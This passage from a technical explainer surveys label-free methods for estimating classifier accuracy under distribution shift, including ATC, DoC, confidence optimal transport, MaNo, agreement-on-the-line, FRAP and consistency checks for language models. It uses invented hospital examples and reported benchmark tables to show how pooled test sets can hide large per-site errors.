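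ATC's errors on some individual target sets are also much larger than its average error. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) plotted its estimates for individual target sets in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. For some versions of Nonliving-26, ATC estimated accuracy at about 90% when the model was wrong on nearly every image.

Garg and colleagues fitted the regression version of DoC on labelled data from other shifts with familiar subgroups, then applied it to new subgroups. This reduced DoC's average error from 24 to 14 points on Living-17 and from 30 to 18 on Nonliving-26, but ATC, with no regression, was still more accurate on three of the four BREEDS datasets.

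### Why the threshold can transfer

Garg and colleagues had no general proof that a threshold set on source data would work elsewhere, but they analysed a simple model in which it does. The model has a spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in the source data but may not be at another site. The following version uses invented numbers.

A classifier detects a disease from two features. One is a lesion measurement, which is spread evenly between 1 and 11 in ill patients and between −11 and −1 in healthy ones. The other is a scanner marker, either +1 or −1. The source hospitals sent most patients with suspected disease to one scanner, so the marker matches the diagnosis (+1 for ill, −1 for healthy) in 90% of patients. The measurement alone would give perfect accuracy, but training typically produces a classifier that uses both features. This one adds four times the marker to the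 measurement and predicts "ill" if the total is positive.

When the marker agrees with the diagnosis, the total is at least 5 away from zero on the correct side, so the prediction is always right. When the marker disagrees, an ill patient's total lies between −3 and 7, and the classifier is wrong on the 30% of these patients whose total is negative. The same holds for healthy patients with the signs reversed. The marker disagrees in 10% of source patients, so 3% of source predictions are wrong and accuracy is 97%.

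Confidence increases with the total's distance from zero. ATC sets the threshold at a distance of 1.5 so that 3% of source patients fall below it. These patients all have a disagreeing marker, and they make up 30% of patients with such a marker. The classifier is wrong about half of them. Its other errors, which for ill patients have totals between −3 and −1.5, are above the threshold and are exactly as common as the correct predictions below it.

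At a new hospital, the choice of scanner is unrelated to the diagnosis, so the marker disagrees in half of the patients. The classifier is wrong for 30% of that half, so its true accuracy is 85%. ATC's estimate is also 85%, because 30% of the same half score below the threshold. If the classifier turns its totals into probabilities with the softmax function, AC gives 93% and DoC 92%.

The threshold transfers because the shift changes only how many patients have a disagreeing marker, not what those patients look like. Setting the threshold accurately requires enough such patients at the source hospitals. With 10,000 source patients, of whom about 1,000 have a disagreeing marker, Garg and colleagues' theorem guarantees with 95% probability that ATC's error is at most about 7 points.

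The guarantee fails if the range of the measurement changes, which Garg and colleagues call a change of support. Suppose the new hospital sees only borderline patients, with measurements between 1 and 4 if they are ill and between −4 and −1 if they are healthy. Every patient with a disagreeing marker now gets a wrong prediction, but only half of those patients are below the threshold. If half of all patients have a disagreeing marker, the true accuracy is 50% and ATC's estimate is 75%.

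ATC's estimate can still be correct after a smaller change. If the measurements ran from 1 to 7 and from −7 to −1, the hospital would be missing only patients whom the classifier gets right with high confidence. The true accuracy and ATC's estimate would both be 75%. ATC's estimate is the same for the other hospital, where it is 25 points too high.

### Counting unfamiliar inputs as errors

Several later methods try to correct the overestimates. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) argue that confidence is least reliable for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Their method checks for such inputs using the network's embedding, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into class scores.

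For each input, the method finds the 25 training examples with the closest embeddings and calculates the average distance to them. It sets a cutoff that 99% of labelled source examples fall within. The method counts a target input beyond the cutoff as wrong, whatever its confidence. The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs that are both within the cutoff and above ATC's threshold. In the case at the start of this section, 75% of the new hospital's cases are above the threshold. If 5% of all cases were above the threshold but beyond the cutoff, the estimate would fall to 70%.

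Roschewitz and Glocker tested the method on 18 or 30 models per dataset. The figures are average absolute errors in percentage points.

| Target data | DoC | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, new subgroups | 21.1 | 18.0 | 15.9 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 24.3 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| FMoW | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| iWildCam | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

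The check improved the estimates only slightly on new subgroups, so many of the confident mistakes there must have involved images whose embeddings resembled those of the source data. On iWildCam the check made the estimates worse, which Roschewitz and Glocker attribute to animal classes missing from the source data used to set the cutoff. Using a separate cutoff for each class reduced the estimation error on the other four datasets but raised it to 9.1 points on iWildCam.

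The check can only lower an estimate. It assumes the model is wrong about every patient whose test result never occurs in the source data. This is cautious when there are few such patients, but if a new scanner moved every image beyond the cutoff, the estimated accuracy would be zero even if the model worked perfectly. Roschewitz and Glocker accept this risk because a low estimate would prompt an audit, while a high one could lead to unsafe use.

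### Matching predictions to the source class mix

Confidence optimal transport (COT), by Lu and colleagues, uses another warning sign, a change in how often the model predicts each class. Suppose half of the source patients were ill. At a new site, the model predicts "ill" for 2 of 10 patients and "healthy" for 8, each with a confidence of 0.9. AC estimates 90% accuracy. But if half of these patients are ill too, at least 3 of the "healthy" predictions are wrong, so accuracy is at most 70%.

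COT builds this reasoning into the estimate. It takes a set of labels in the source proportions, here 5 "ill" and 5 "healthy", and assigns one to each patient. The penalty for each label is 1 minus the probability the model gave it for that patient. COT finds the assignment with the lowest total penalty and uses the average penalty as the estimated error rate. In the example, 7 patients get the label the model predicted, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and 3 get the other label, with a penalty of 0.9 each. The average penalty is 0.34, so the estimated accuracy is 66%.

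AC is the same calculation as COT but with no limit on how often each label can occur, so every patient gets the predicted label, which gives the lowest possible error estimate. COT's accuracy estimate can therefore never be higher than AC's. According to *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), COT needs only the class proportions from the source hospitals, so nobody has to store their patients' data.

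A variant called COTT applies a threshold to the costs, as ATC does to confidence. It sets the threshold so that the share of source cases with costs above it equals the source error rate, then uses the share of target cases above the same threshold as the estimated error rate. On new subgroups of Nonliving-26, Lu and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average of 31.4 points for AC, 17.8 for COT, 16.6 for ATC with negative entropy and 10.5 for COTT.

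Both methods assume that each class is as common at the new site as in the source data. If only 2 of the 10 patients above are actually ill, the model may well be 90% accurate, in which case COT's estimate of 66% is far too low. COT would also underestimate accuracy at the clinic in the previous section, where the sign of illness had become rarer. If the model's confidence there equals the share of source patients it gets right, COT gives an accuracy of 69%. The true accuracy is 81% under prevalence shift and 87% under covariate shift.

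Lu and colleagues saw this effect on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. The class mix differed between source and target, and COTT overestimated the error rate. Its estimates were off by 4.7 points on average, compared with 2.3 for ATC and 1.5 for AC. COT did well on Camelyon17, where its average error in Roschewitz and Glocker's tests was 3.1 points, less than half of ATC's. But the balanced Camelyon17 patches suit COT better than the slides of a working hospital would.

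### Scores that are not accuracies

Some newer methods give a score instead of an accuracy. *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, MaNo, which is based on the size of the model's outputs. MaNo first turns the raw class scores for each input into positive numbers that add up to 1, normally with the softmax function. If the model's outputs on the whole target set look too uncertain, it replaces the exponential in softmax with 1 + q + q²/2, where q is the raw score, so that large scores have less influence. It then raises the resulting numbers to the fourth power, averages them over all inputs and classes, and takes the fourth root.

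The MaNo score lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the model is more certain. With two classes and the softmax function, a model that is completely certain about every input scores 0.84, and one that is completely undecided scores 0.50. With ten classes, those scores are 0.56 and 0.10, so a score of 0.56 doesn't mean that the model is 56% accurate.

Xie and colleagues mainly report how closely the MaNo score follows accuracy across target sets. On DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in different styles such as photographs and sketches, the average R² was 0.90 for MaNo, 0.67 for mean confidence and 0.51 for ATC. Turning the score into an accuracy estimate requires fitting a line to labelled shifted sets, as in the regression version of DoC.

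Xie and colleagues tried this by fitting the line on 90% of their target sets and estimating accuracy on the rest. On DomainNet, MaNo and mean confidence, fitted the same way, both had an average error of 4.6 points, even though MaNo had a much higher R². On Office-Home, a similar collection of everyday objects, the average error was 3.1 points for MaNo and 1.8 for mean confidence.

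## How can agreement between models reveal their accuracy?

A hospital with several models for the same task can count, without labels, how often their predictions match. If two models disagree on a scan's diagnosis, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, both may be right or both may have made the same mistake. Every method based on agreement therefore assumes something about how often models share their mistakes.

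### Disagreement between two training runs

The simplest method is to train one model twice and measure how often the two versions disagree. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of networks with the same design that differed only in some random aspect of training. If each network is wrong on 10% of cases, the two could disagree on from 0% of cases, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they are never wrong on the same case. In practice, they disagreed about as often as each was wrong. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

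| What differed between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The last two rows are the useful ones for a model's developer, who can repeat the training on the same data and needs no second labelled set. Estimates made this way overstate accuracy by about 3 points.

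Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and error rates by the calibration of the whole ensemble of possible training runs, not of a single network. Take the scans that 80% of runs classify as "tumour" and 20% as "healthy". Two runs picked at random disagree on such a scan with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these scans really show a tumour. On average, a run misses 20% of those and wrongly reports a tumour in 80% of the rest, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. More generally, when a share q of runs classify a group of scans as "tumour", both rates are 2q(1 − q), so they also match over the data as a whole.

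The disagreement rate matches the error rate only when the runs are calibrated. If 80% of runs predicted a tumour on each scan in a group, but only 60% of those scans showed one, the error rate would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%, while two runs would still disagree on 32% of the scans.

The proof holds for any target data on which the ensemble is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues tried this on PACS, which shows the same seven kinds of object as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on each of the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error rate for all but three of the twelve combinations: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

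Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on the target requires target labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. They also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on data like the training data. The method is therefore least reliable when its estimated error is high. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration requires labels, and suggest that calibration may be safe to assume only when the target resembles the source.

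Kirsch and Gal also show that the rate of agreement equals the accuracy an ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct. Estimating accuracy from agreement is therefore similar to using average confidence (AC), except that it uses the votes of many training runs instead of one model's softmax outputs. A second training run gives the hospital a different measure of confidence, but doesn't independently check whether that confidence is justified.

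### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, dropped the assumption that agreement equals accuracy. They looked instead at how each of them changes between source and target. For many different neural networks, they plotted target accuracy against source accuracy, as Miller and colleagues had done. On the same axes they plotted, for pairs of networks, target agreement against source agreement. They applied the probit transform to both. Three regularities emerged:

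1. Where the accuracies lay close to a straight line (R² of 0.95 or more), the agreements did too.
2. The two lines then had almost the same slope and intercept.
3. Where the accuracies did not lie close to a line (R² of 0.75 or less), neither did the agreements.

On the FMoW satellite images, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a model with 60% source accuracy, the accuracy line gives a target accuracy of 53% and the agreement line gives 55%. The two lines matched least well on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, where for a model with 95% source accuracy the accuracy line gives 84% and the agreement line gives 88%.

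The match between the agreement line and the accuracy line doesn't follow from the work on repeated training runs, because it held for pairs of networks with different designs, and for most pairs agreement did not equal accuracy in either place. The match failed for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, whose agreements often lay on a line, but not on the accuracy line.

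### ALine-S and ALine-D

If the two lines coincide, the agreement line can stand in for the accuracy line, which a hospital can't draw without labels. The simpler of the two algorithms by Baek and colleagues, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. For every pair of models, measure the rate of agreement on source data and on target data.
2. Apply the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to these rates and fit a line through them, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
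3. For each model, calculate a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.
4. Reverse the transform to get the estimated target accuracy.

Suppose the fitted slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.3. A model with 90% source accuracy has a transformed accuracy of 1.28, and 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85. Reversing the transform gives an estimate of about 80%.

ALine-S gives the same estimate to all models with the same source accuracy, even if one of them behaves strangely at the new hospital. ALine-D also uses each model's own agreement with the others there. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, the gap between them at the target must be a times the gap at the source, on the transformed scale. For models h and h′, this means

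average of Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) for h and h′ = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · [average of Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) for h and h′ − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)].

Everything on the right side of the equation is known. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and ALine-D finds the target accuracies that best fit all of them. ALine-D needs at least three models, because two models give only one equation with two unknowns.

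Suppose models A, B and C all have 90% source accuracy, each pair agrees on 88% of source cases, and the slope is again 0.9. At the new hospital, A and B agree on 78% of cases, but C agrees with each of them on only 74%. The equations give an average probit-transformed accuracy of 0.87 for A and B, and 0.74 for C paired with either of them. The solution is 0.87 for both A and B and 0.61 for C, which means accuracies of 81% for A and B and 73% for C. With the intercept of −0.3, ALine-S would give 80% for all three.

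### Errors with and without a line

Baek and colleagues tested the algorithms on many networks, including 161 for FMoW, 157 for iWildCam and 269 for Camelyon17. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points for some of their target sets. "Plain agreement" means using the agreement between two networks as the estimate of their accuracy.

| Target data | R² of the agreement line | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement |
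|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| iWildCam | 0.42 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.23 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

Where the linear relationship held, ALine-D's estimates were usually within 1 to 4 points of the true accuracy, but so were those of average thresholded confidence (ATC), which requires only one model. Despite these similar averages, ATC did poorly on models with low target accuracy, while ALine-D did about equally well on good and bad models. This difference matters to a hospital worried that its model is inaccurate.

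On iWildCam and Camelyon17, ALine-D's error was less than half of ATC's, even though neither accuracy nor agreement followed a linear trend. Baek and colleagues had no explanation for this. ATC's figures depend on which models are tested. Roschewitz and Glocker, using other networks, found that ATC's error was about 7 points on both datasets. On iWildCam, AC's error was 4.5 points, slightly lower than ALine-D's.

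The Camelyon17 result is the only one in the table for a single hospital, and its agreement line shows why an average error can mislead. The line has slope 0.381 and intercept 0.075, so ALine-S estimates 76% accuracy for every model with 95% source accuracy. In tests by Miller and colleagues, such models ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the hospital, so the estimate would be 26 points too high for the worst of them and 19 points too low for the best. ALine-D can distinguish such models by their agreement with others, which probably explains its smaller error. But its 5.5-point error is still an average over 269 models, and a hospital considering one model doesn't know how large the error is for that model.

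Few hospitals have 269 models, but the method can work with far fewer. In three of the tests, fewer than 15 networks were enough to keep the errors small. Baek and colleagues also tried it with copies of a model saved at different stages of a single training run, and the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. A vendor that keeps such copies could apply the method to a single product, but a hospital that receives only the finished model could not.

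### The agreement line as a warning

Baek and colleagues propose checking the estimate with the R² of the agreement line, which a hospital can calculate without labels. If R² is low, the first regularity implies that the accuracies don't follow a line either, so the hospital should distrust the estimate. If R² is high, the third regularity implies that the accuracies follow a line, and the second implies that it is the same line as the agreement line. Anyone using this check would have had reason to distrust the estimates for Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

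This reasoning is sound only if the three regularities hold at the new hospital, and they were observed on other datasets. The evidence for the third is thin in the main experiments, where only iWildCam and Camelyon17 had weak lines. The check also has the general limit of label-free estimates, because R² depends only on the models' predictions. Suppose a new hospital differs from the source hospitals only in recording borderline lesions as tumours. If 10% of scans show such lesions and the models have learned to call them healthy, every pair of models agrees exactly as often as before. The agreement line is then perfect, with slope 1 and intercept 0, and a model with 90% source accuracy gets an estimate of 90%, although its true accuracy at the new hospital is 80%.

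Shared mistakes are a more common problem, but they don't always make the estimate inaccurate. The invented disease detector described earlier combines a lesion measurement with a scanner marker. The marker disagrees with the diagnosis in 10% of source patients and 50% of patients at a new hospital. Three versions of the detector might multiply the marker by 4, 5 and 6. Each is wrong when the marker disagrees with the diagnosis and the measurement's absolute value is smaller than that version's multiplier. The version that multiplies by 6 therefore makes all the mistakes of the other two and some of its own.

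| | Source | New hospital, usual patients (1 to 11) | New hospital, borderline patients (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 4, 5 and 6 | 97, 96, 95% | 85, 80, 75% | 50, 50, 50% |
| Agreement of 4 and 5 | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Agreement of 5 and 6 | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Agreement of 4 and 6 | 98% | 90% | 100% |

With the usual patients, plain agreement greatly overestimates accuracy because the three versions share most of their mistakes. ALine-S still gives estimates of 85, 81 and 77%, all within 2 points of the true accuracies. This works because the versions also shared most of their mistakes at the source, and errors and disagreements both became five times as common.

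With only borderline patients, all three versions agree on everyone but are right about half, because they are all wrong whenever a patient's marker disagrees with the diagnosis. A hospital whose patients all had measurements above 6 would also see 100% agreement, but there the models would be right about everyone.

ALine-D can also rate a worse model above a better one. It rated model C 8 points below A and B because C often disagreed with them. If A and B both rely on a scanner marker that no longer predicts the label, and C doesn't, C may be the best of the three.

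### When models learn the same spurious feature

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested what happens when training data contain a strong spurious feature. In one of their datasets, most cats were photographed indoors and most dogs outdoors. They trained 500 models on each dataset. Typically, 90% of the training images came from a majority group, such as indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and 10% from a minority group in which the background was misleading. In the target data, each group made up half. A model that is right on 95% of the majority and 55% of the minority would have 91% accuracy on data with the training mix and 75% on the target data.

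In the three datasets with a spurious feature, the relation between source and target accuracy was curved, even after the probit transform. In three others, where the minority group was rare but there was no spurious feature, the transform made the relation linear. Liang and colleagues also varied the strength of the spurious feature while keeping the number of training images and the size of each group fixed. The relation became more curved as the feature got stronger. In some ranges, models that were better on the majority group were consistently worse on the minority group.

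They also plotted agreement. Without a spurious feature, it matched accuracy almost perfectly. With one, the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high. They attribute this to the models all relying on the background to some extent and so making the same mistakes. Shared mistakes did little harm in the invented example above because agreement and accuracy changed together, which did not happen in these three datasets.

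A hospital that plotted its models' agreements might notice the curve and suspect a problem, but the plot would not show how far below the curve the accuracies lay. Adding more models trained on the same source data does not help, because they can learn the same spurious feature. At a single site, that feature could easily be a scanner, a camera's background or a local referral habit.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

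Most networks in these experiments were trained at length for one task. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and adapt it briefly to their task. Models adapted from the same foundation model remain similar, so they may share too many mistakes for their agreement to reveal their accuracy.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making such models differ: giving each a new, randomly initialised final layer, showing each the training data in a different order, or training each on a different random tenth of the data. The table gives ALine-D's error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 44% for a true accuracy of 40% counts as 10% off.

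| Target data | Random final layer | Different order | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only random final layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the models agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, so agreement suggested that little had changed. On ordinary test data, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that different training data gave the closest match. For a network trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data, any of the three methods was good enough.

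ALine also worked well on language tasks with sets of models adapted from different foundation models, such as Llama, GPT-2 and OPT. It did not work well with versions of one language model taken from different stages of pretraining and used without adaptation. Someone who wants to apply ALine to a fine-tuned model has to deliberately create the right kind of variation among models, which requires the source data.

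The same experiments were a harder test of the R² check. The researchers counted datasets with an R² of 0.95 or less as failing the check and reported them separately.

| Target data | R² of the agreement line | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with glass blur | 0.93 | 63% | 66% | 25% |
| ImageNet with random noise | 0.89 | 47% | 50% | 13% |
| ImageNet with glass blur | 0.87 | 72% | 74% | 16% |
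| iWildCam | 0.85 | 25% | 22% | 37% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 6% | 10% | 6% |

The estimates were off by about two-thirds of the true accuracy even with an R² of 0.93, which would be excellent in most fields. Camelyon17 had the lowest R² and by far the smallest errors. A low R² is therefore a reason for caution, but a poor guide to the size of the error. Estimates that passed the check could also be wrong. On Office-Home, where the models had to recognise everyday objects in a new style, ALine-D was off by 13 to 18% although the lines were strong, which is 8 to 11 points for a true accuracy of 60%.

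These results also conflict with the earlier finding that ATC does worse than ALine-D when there is no line. On four of the five datasets above, ATC did at least as well as both versions of ALine, and sometimes much better. The 2022 result for Camelyon17 therefore can't be taken as a rule for hospitals, because ALine-D had less than half of ATC's error with one collection of models but more error than ATC with another.

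### A foundation model as an outside reference

Models trained on the same source data can share mistakes that come from that data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the model being evaluated with one that was not trained on that data. Its method, FRAP, uses CLIP or SigLIP, foundation models that match images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with each class name.

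CLIP's raw probabilities are nearly equal for all classes, so FRAP first applies temperature scaling. It chooses the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities on the target images as close as possible to those of the tested model. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. The score for an image is the chance that a class drawn from the tested model's probabilities matches one drawn from this average. FRAP sets a threshold on source data, as ATC does, and counts target images that score below it as errors.

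Suppose the model gives a scan a 0.9 probability of "tumour". If the reference gives "tumour" 0.7, the average is 0.81 and the score is 0.75. If the reference gives "healthy" 0.7 instead, the average for "tumour" falls to 0.64 and the score to 0.61. With a threshold of 0.7, FRAP would count the prediction as correct in the first case and wrong in the second.

Li and colleagues tested FRAP on 18 target sets. Its average error was 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP, compared with 6.7 for COTT (the thresholded version of confidence optimal transport), about 8.5 for ATC and 14.9 for plain disagreement between training runs. They did not include ALine. FRAP with CLIP was the best method on six of the sets. On CIFAR-10.1 and similar re-collected photographs, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the best older method. But its error was 12.4 points on handwritten digits, compared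 with 2.0 for difference of confidences, and 3.4 on FMoW, compared with 2.3 for ATC.

The outside knowledge accounts for only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points.

FRAP's success depends on how well the reference model can recognise what the images show. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, is well suited to photographs of animals and vehicles. The 18 sets contain no medical images, and a reference model that can't recognise a tumour would be little help in estimating a pathology model's accuracy. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose a suitable reference model, a choice that a hospital would also have to make without labels.

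### Consistency within a language model

A language model can also be compared with itself. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) do this with two-part questions. They ask the model the whole question, then ask the two parts in turn, inserting the first answer into the second part. When asked directly whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* married, one model answered Clark Gable, her co-star. When asked in two steps, it named Vivien Leigh and then her two husbands. The mismatch correctly indicated that the direct answer was wrong.

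Matching answers can still be wrong, because consistency can't expose an error that both routes to an answer produce, just as agreement between two models can't expose a mistake they share. For example, when a model was asked for the rainiest place in the state where a certain school is located, it answered "Coastal mountains" both ways, but the expected answer was "the Coast Range".

Bottman and colleagues measured how often the answers of twelve language models matched on four sets of questions. Models with more consistent answers were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. To estimate accuracy from consistency, they fitted a line to eleven of the models and used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth. The average error was 3.0 points and the largest was 13.1. A common alternative is to ask the model the same question ten times and measure how often its answers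 agree. With the same procedure, this measure gave an average error of 4.6 points.

The prediction uses no labels for the twelfth model's answers, but Bottman and colleagues needed labels to fit the line. They fitted a separate line for each set of questions, using the other eleven models' graded answers to those questions. For a hospital with no graded answers to its own questions, the consistency rate is a score like MaNo's. To convert it into an accuracy estimate, the hospital would have to use a line fitted to other questions and assume that it still applies.

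## Why can an estimate be right for the pool and wrong for each site?

Many of the tests described so far compare one estimate with the true accuracy on a whole test set. If that set mixes cases from several hospitals, the estimate can be almost exactly right for the set but far off for the hospitals in it. For average confidence (AC), difference of confidences (DoC) and average thresholded confidence (ATC), this follows from simple arithmetic.

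### How errors cancel

Suppose site i supplies a share wᵢ of the cases in a pool. ATC's estimate for the pool is the share of all cases that score at or above the threshold. The threshold comes from source data and is the same at every site, so the pooled estimate is the average of the site estimates, weighted by wᵢ. AC's estimate is a mean over cases and averages in the same way. DoC only adds a constant to AC's estimate, and that constant also comes from source data. True accuracy is a mean over cases too, with 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each mistake. Therefore

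pooled error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ,

where eᵢ is estimated minus true accuracy at site i. The site errors keep their signs, so an overestimate at one site offsets an underestimate at another. The following table uses invented figures.

| | Share of cases | True accuracy | Estimate | Error | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 50% | 95% | 88% | −7 | −3.5 |
| Hospital 2 | 30% | 85% | 84% | −1 | −0.3 |
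| Hospital 3 | 20% | 60% | 75% | +15 | +3.0 |
| Pool | 100% | 85.0% | 84.2% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A vendor that tested the estimator on the pool would find it off by less than one percentage point, but the estimate for hospital 3 would be 15 points too high. If the vendor gave hospital 3 only the pooled estimate of 84.2%, that figure would be 24 points too high.

The small pooled error also depends on each hospital's share of the cases. If hospital 3 supplied 60% and the other two 20% each, the pooled error would be +7.4 points, even though the estimate at each hospital would not change.

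ATC's threshold and DoC's constant make the estimate right for all the source cases together, so if it is too high for one source hospital, it must be too low for another, and the errors cancel. The developer can measure these errors because the source data have labels. At new hospitals the errors need not cancel, and a pooled test can't show whether they did.

A large pooled error is more informative about the sites than a small one, because cancellation between sites can only make the pooled error smaller than the average site error. If an estimate is 5 points off for a pool of cameras, the errors at the cameras must average at least 5 points in size, weighted by number of photographs. If the estimate is 0.5 points off, that average could be 0.5 points or 15.

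Confidence optimal transport (COT) assumes that the class mix is the same as in the source data, so it can be right for a pool even when its estimates for the individual sites are all too low or all too high. In the earlier example, half of the source patients were ill, and COT estimated 66% accuracy for a site where the model predicted "ill" for 2 of every 10 patients. It would give the same estimate for a site where the model predicted "ill" for 8 of every 10. If the two sites are equally large, half of the predictions in their pool are "ill", the same share as in the source, so COT estimates 90% for the pool. If the model is right 90% of the time at both sites, the pooled estimate is correct and each site's estimate is 24 points too low.

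### Estimates squeezed toward the middle

In the three-hospital example, the true accuracies span 35 points and the estimates only 13. This pattern arises when confidence falls along with accuracy, but by less. Suppose an estimator follows the rule

estimate = 85 + 0.4 × (true accuracy − 85).

The estimates for the three hospitals are 89, 85 and 75%, and the estimate for the pool is exactly right. The error at each site is 0.6 × (85 − true accuracy), so the estimate is too low for sites above 85% and too high for sites below it, with the largest overestimates where the model does worst. If the third hospital required 70% accuracy, it would wrongly accept the model, because its estimate is 75% but the true accuracy there is 60%.

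Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested accuracy estimates on 95 batches of 10,000 photographs, each batch with a different type or strength of distortion. The network was 93.9% accurate on the undistorted originals. AC separated the batches with higher accuracy from those with lower accuracy almost perfectly, but its estimates were off by 22.6 points on average, compared with 17.7 for DoC and 6.1 for ATC. DoC corrects for any overconfidence already present on source data, so its large error means that the distortions lowered confidence much less than accuracy.

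A vendor that only wants to know which hospitals to review first can still use squeezed estimates, since 89, 85 and 75% are in the right order. Someone with labelled data from several hospitals could also fit a rule that stretches the estimates back out, as the regression version of DoC does. This would work at a new hospital if the same rule held there.

### One agreement line for several sites

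The ALine methods don't average in this way. The rate at which two models agree is a mean over cases, so the pool's agreement rate is the average of the sites' rates. But ALine-S then applies the probit transform, which is nonlinear, and fits the slope and intercept of a line to the target data, so the line for the pool is not the average of the lines for the sites.

The pooled estimate can still be very close to the average. Suppose that within each of two equally large hospitals, accuracy and agreement follow the same line. The slope is 1 at both hospitals, but the intercept is 0 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B. A model with 90% source accuracy is then 90% accurate at A and 61% accurate at B, so its overall accuracy is 75.5%. If pairs of models agree on 85 to 95% of source cases, their pooled agreement rates fall almost exactly on a line with slope 0.89 and intercept −0.45. Using this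 line, ALine-S estimates an accuracy of 75.6%. That is about 14 points too low for A and 14 points too high for B, but the usual check does not reveal these errors because the R² of the agreement line is nearly 1.

Fitting a separate line to each hospital's unlabelled scans solves the problem in this example, giving estimates of 90% and 61%. This works because the agreement line matches the accuracy line at each hospital. The two lines could match in the pool without matching at each hospital, since agreement could be too high at one and too low at another.

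A separate line for each site is also fitted to fewer scans. If two models agree on 95% of 100 scans, the standard error of that rate is 2.2 percentage points. Because the probit transform stretches the scale near 100%, shifting the whole line by one standard error would change the estimate for a model near 80% accuracy by about 6 points. Adding more pairs of models reduces this error only partly, because every pair is compared on the same 100 scans.

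### Lines that reverse within a test set

In the example above, models that did better on the source data also did better at both hospitals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of cases where such models do worse, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on source data and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly. They then used their algorithm, OODSelect, to search for a subset of target examples, of a given size, on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with source accuracy after the probit transform. A correlation below zero means that models with higher source accuracy tend to do worse on the subset. They chose each subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others.

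On 71,433 chest X-rays, which the models classified as showing a medical finding or not, the correlation was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60. At one TerraIncognita camera location, it was 0.89 for all the photographs and −0.77 for a subset of up to 1,000. For each target set, the table gives the largest subset in which the researchers found a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

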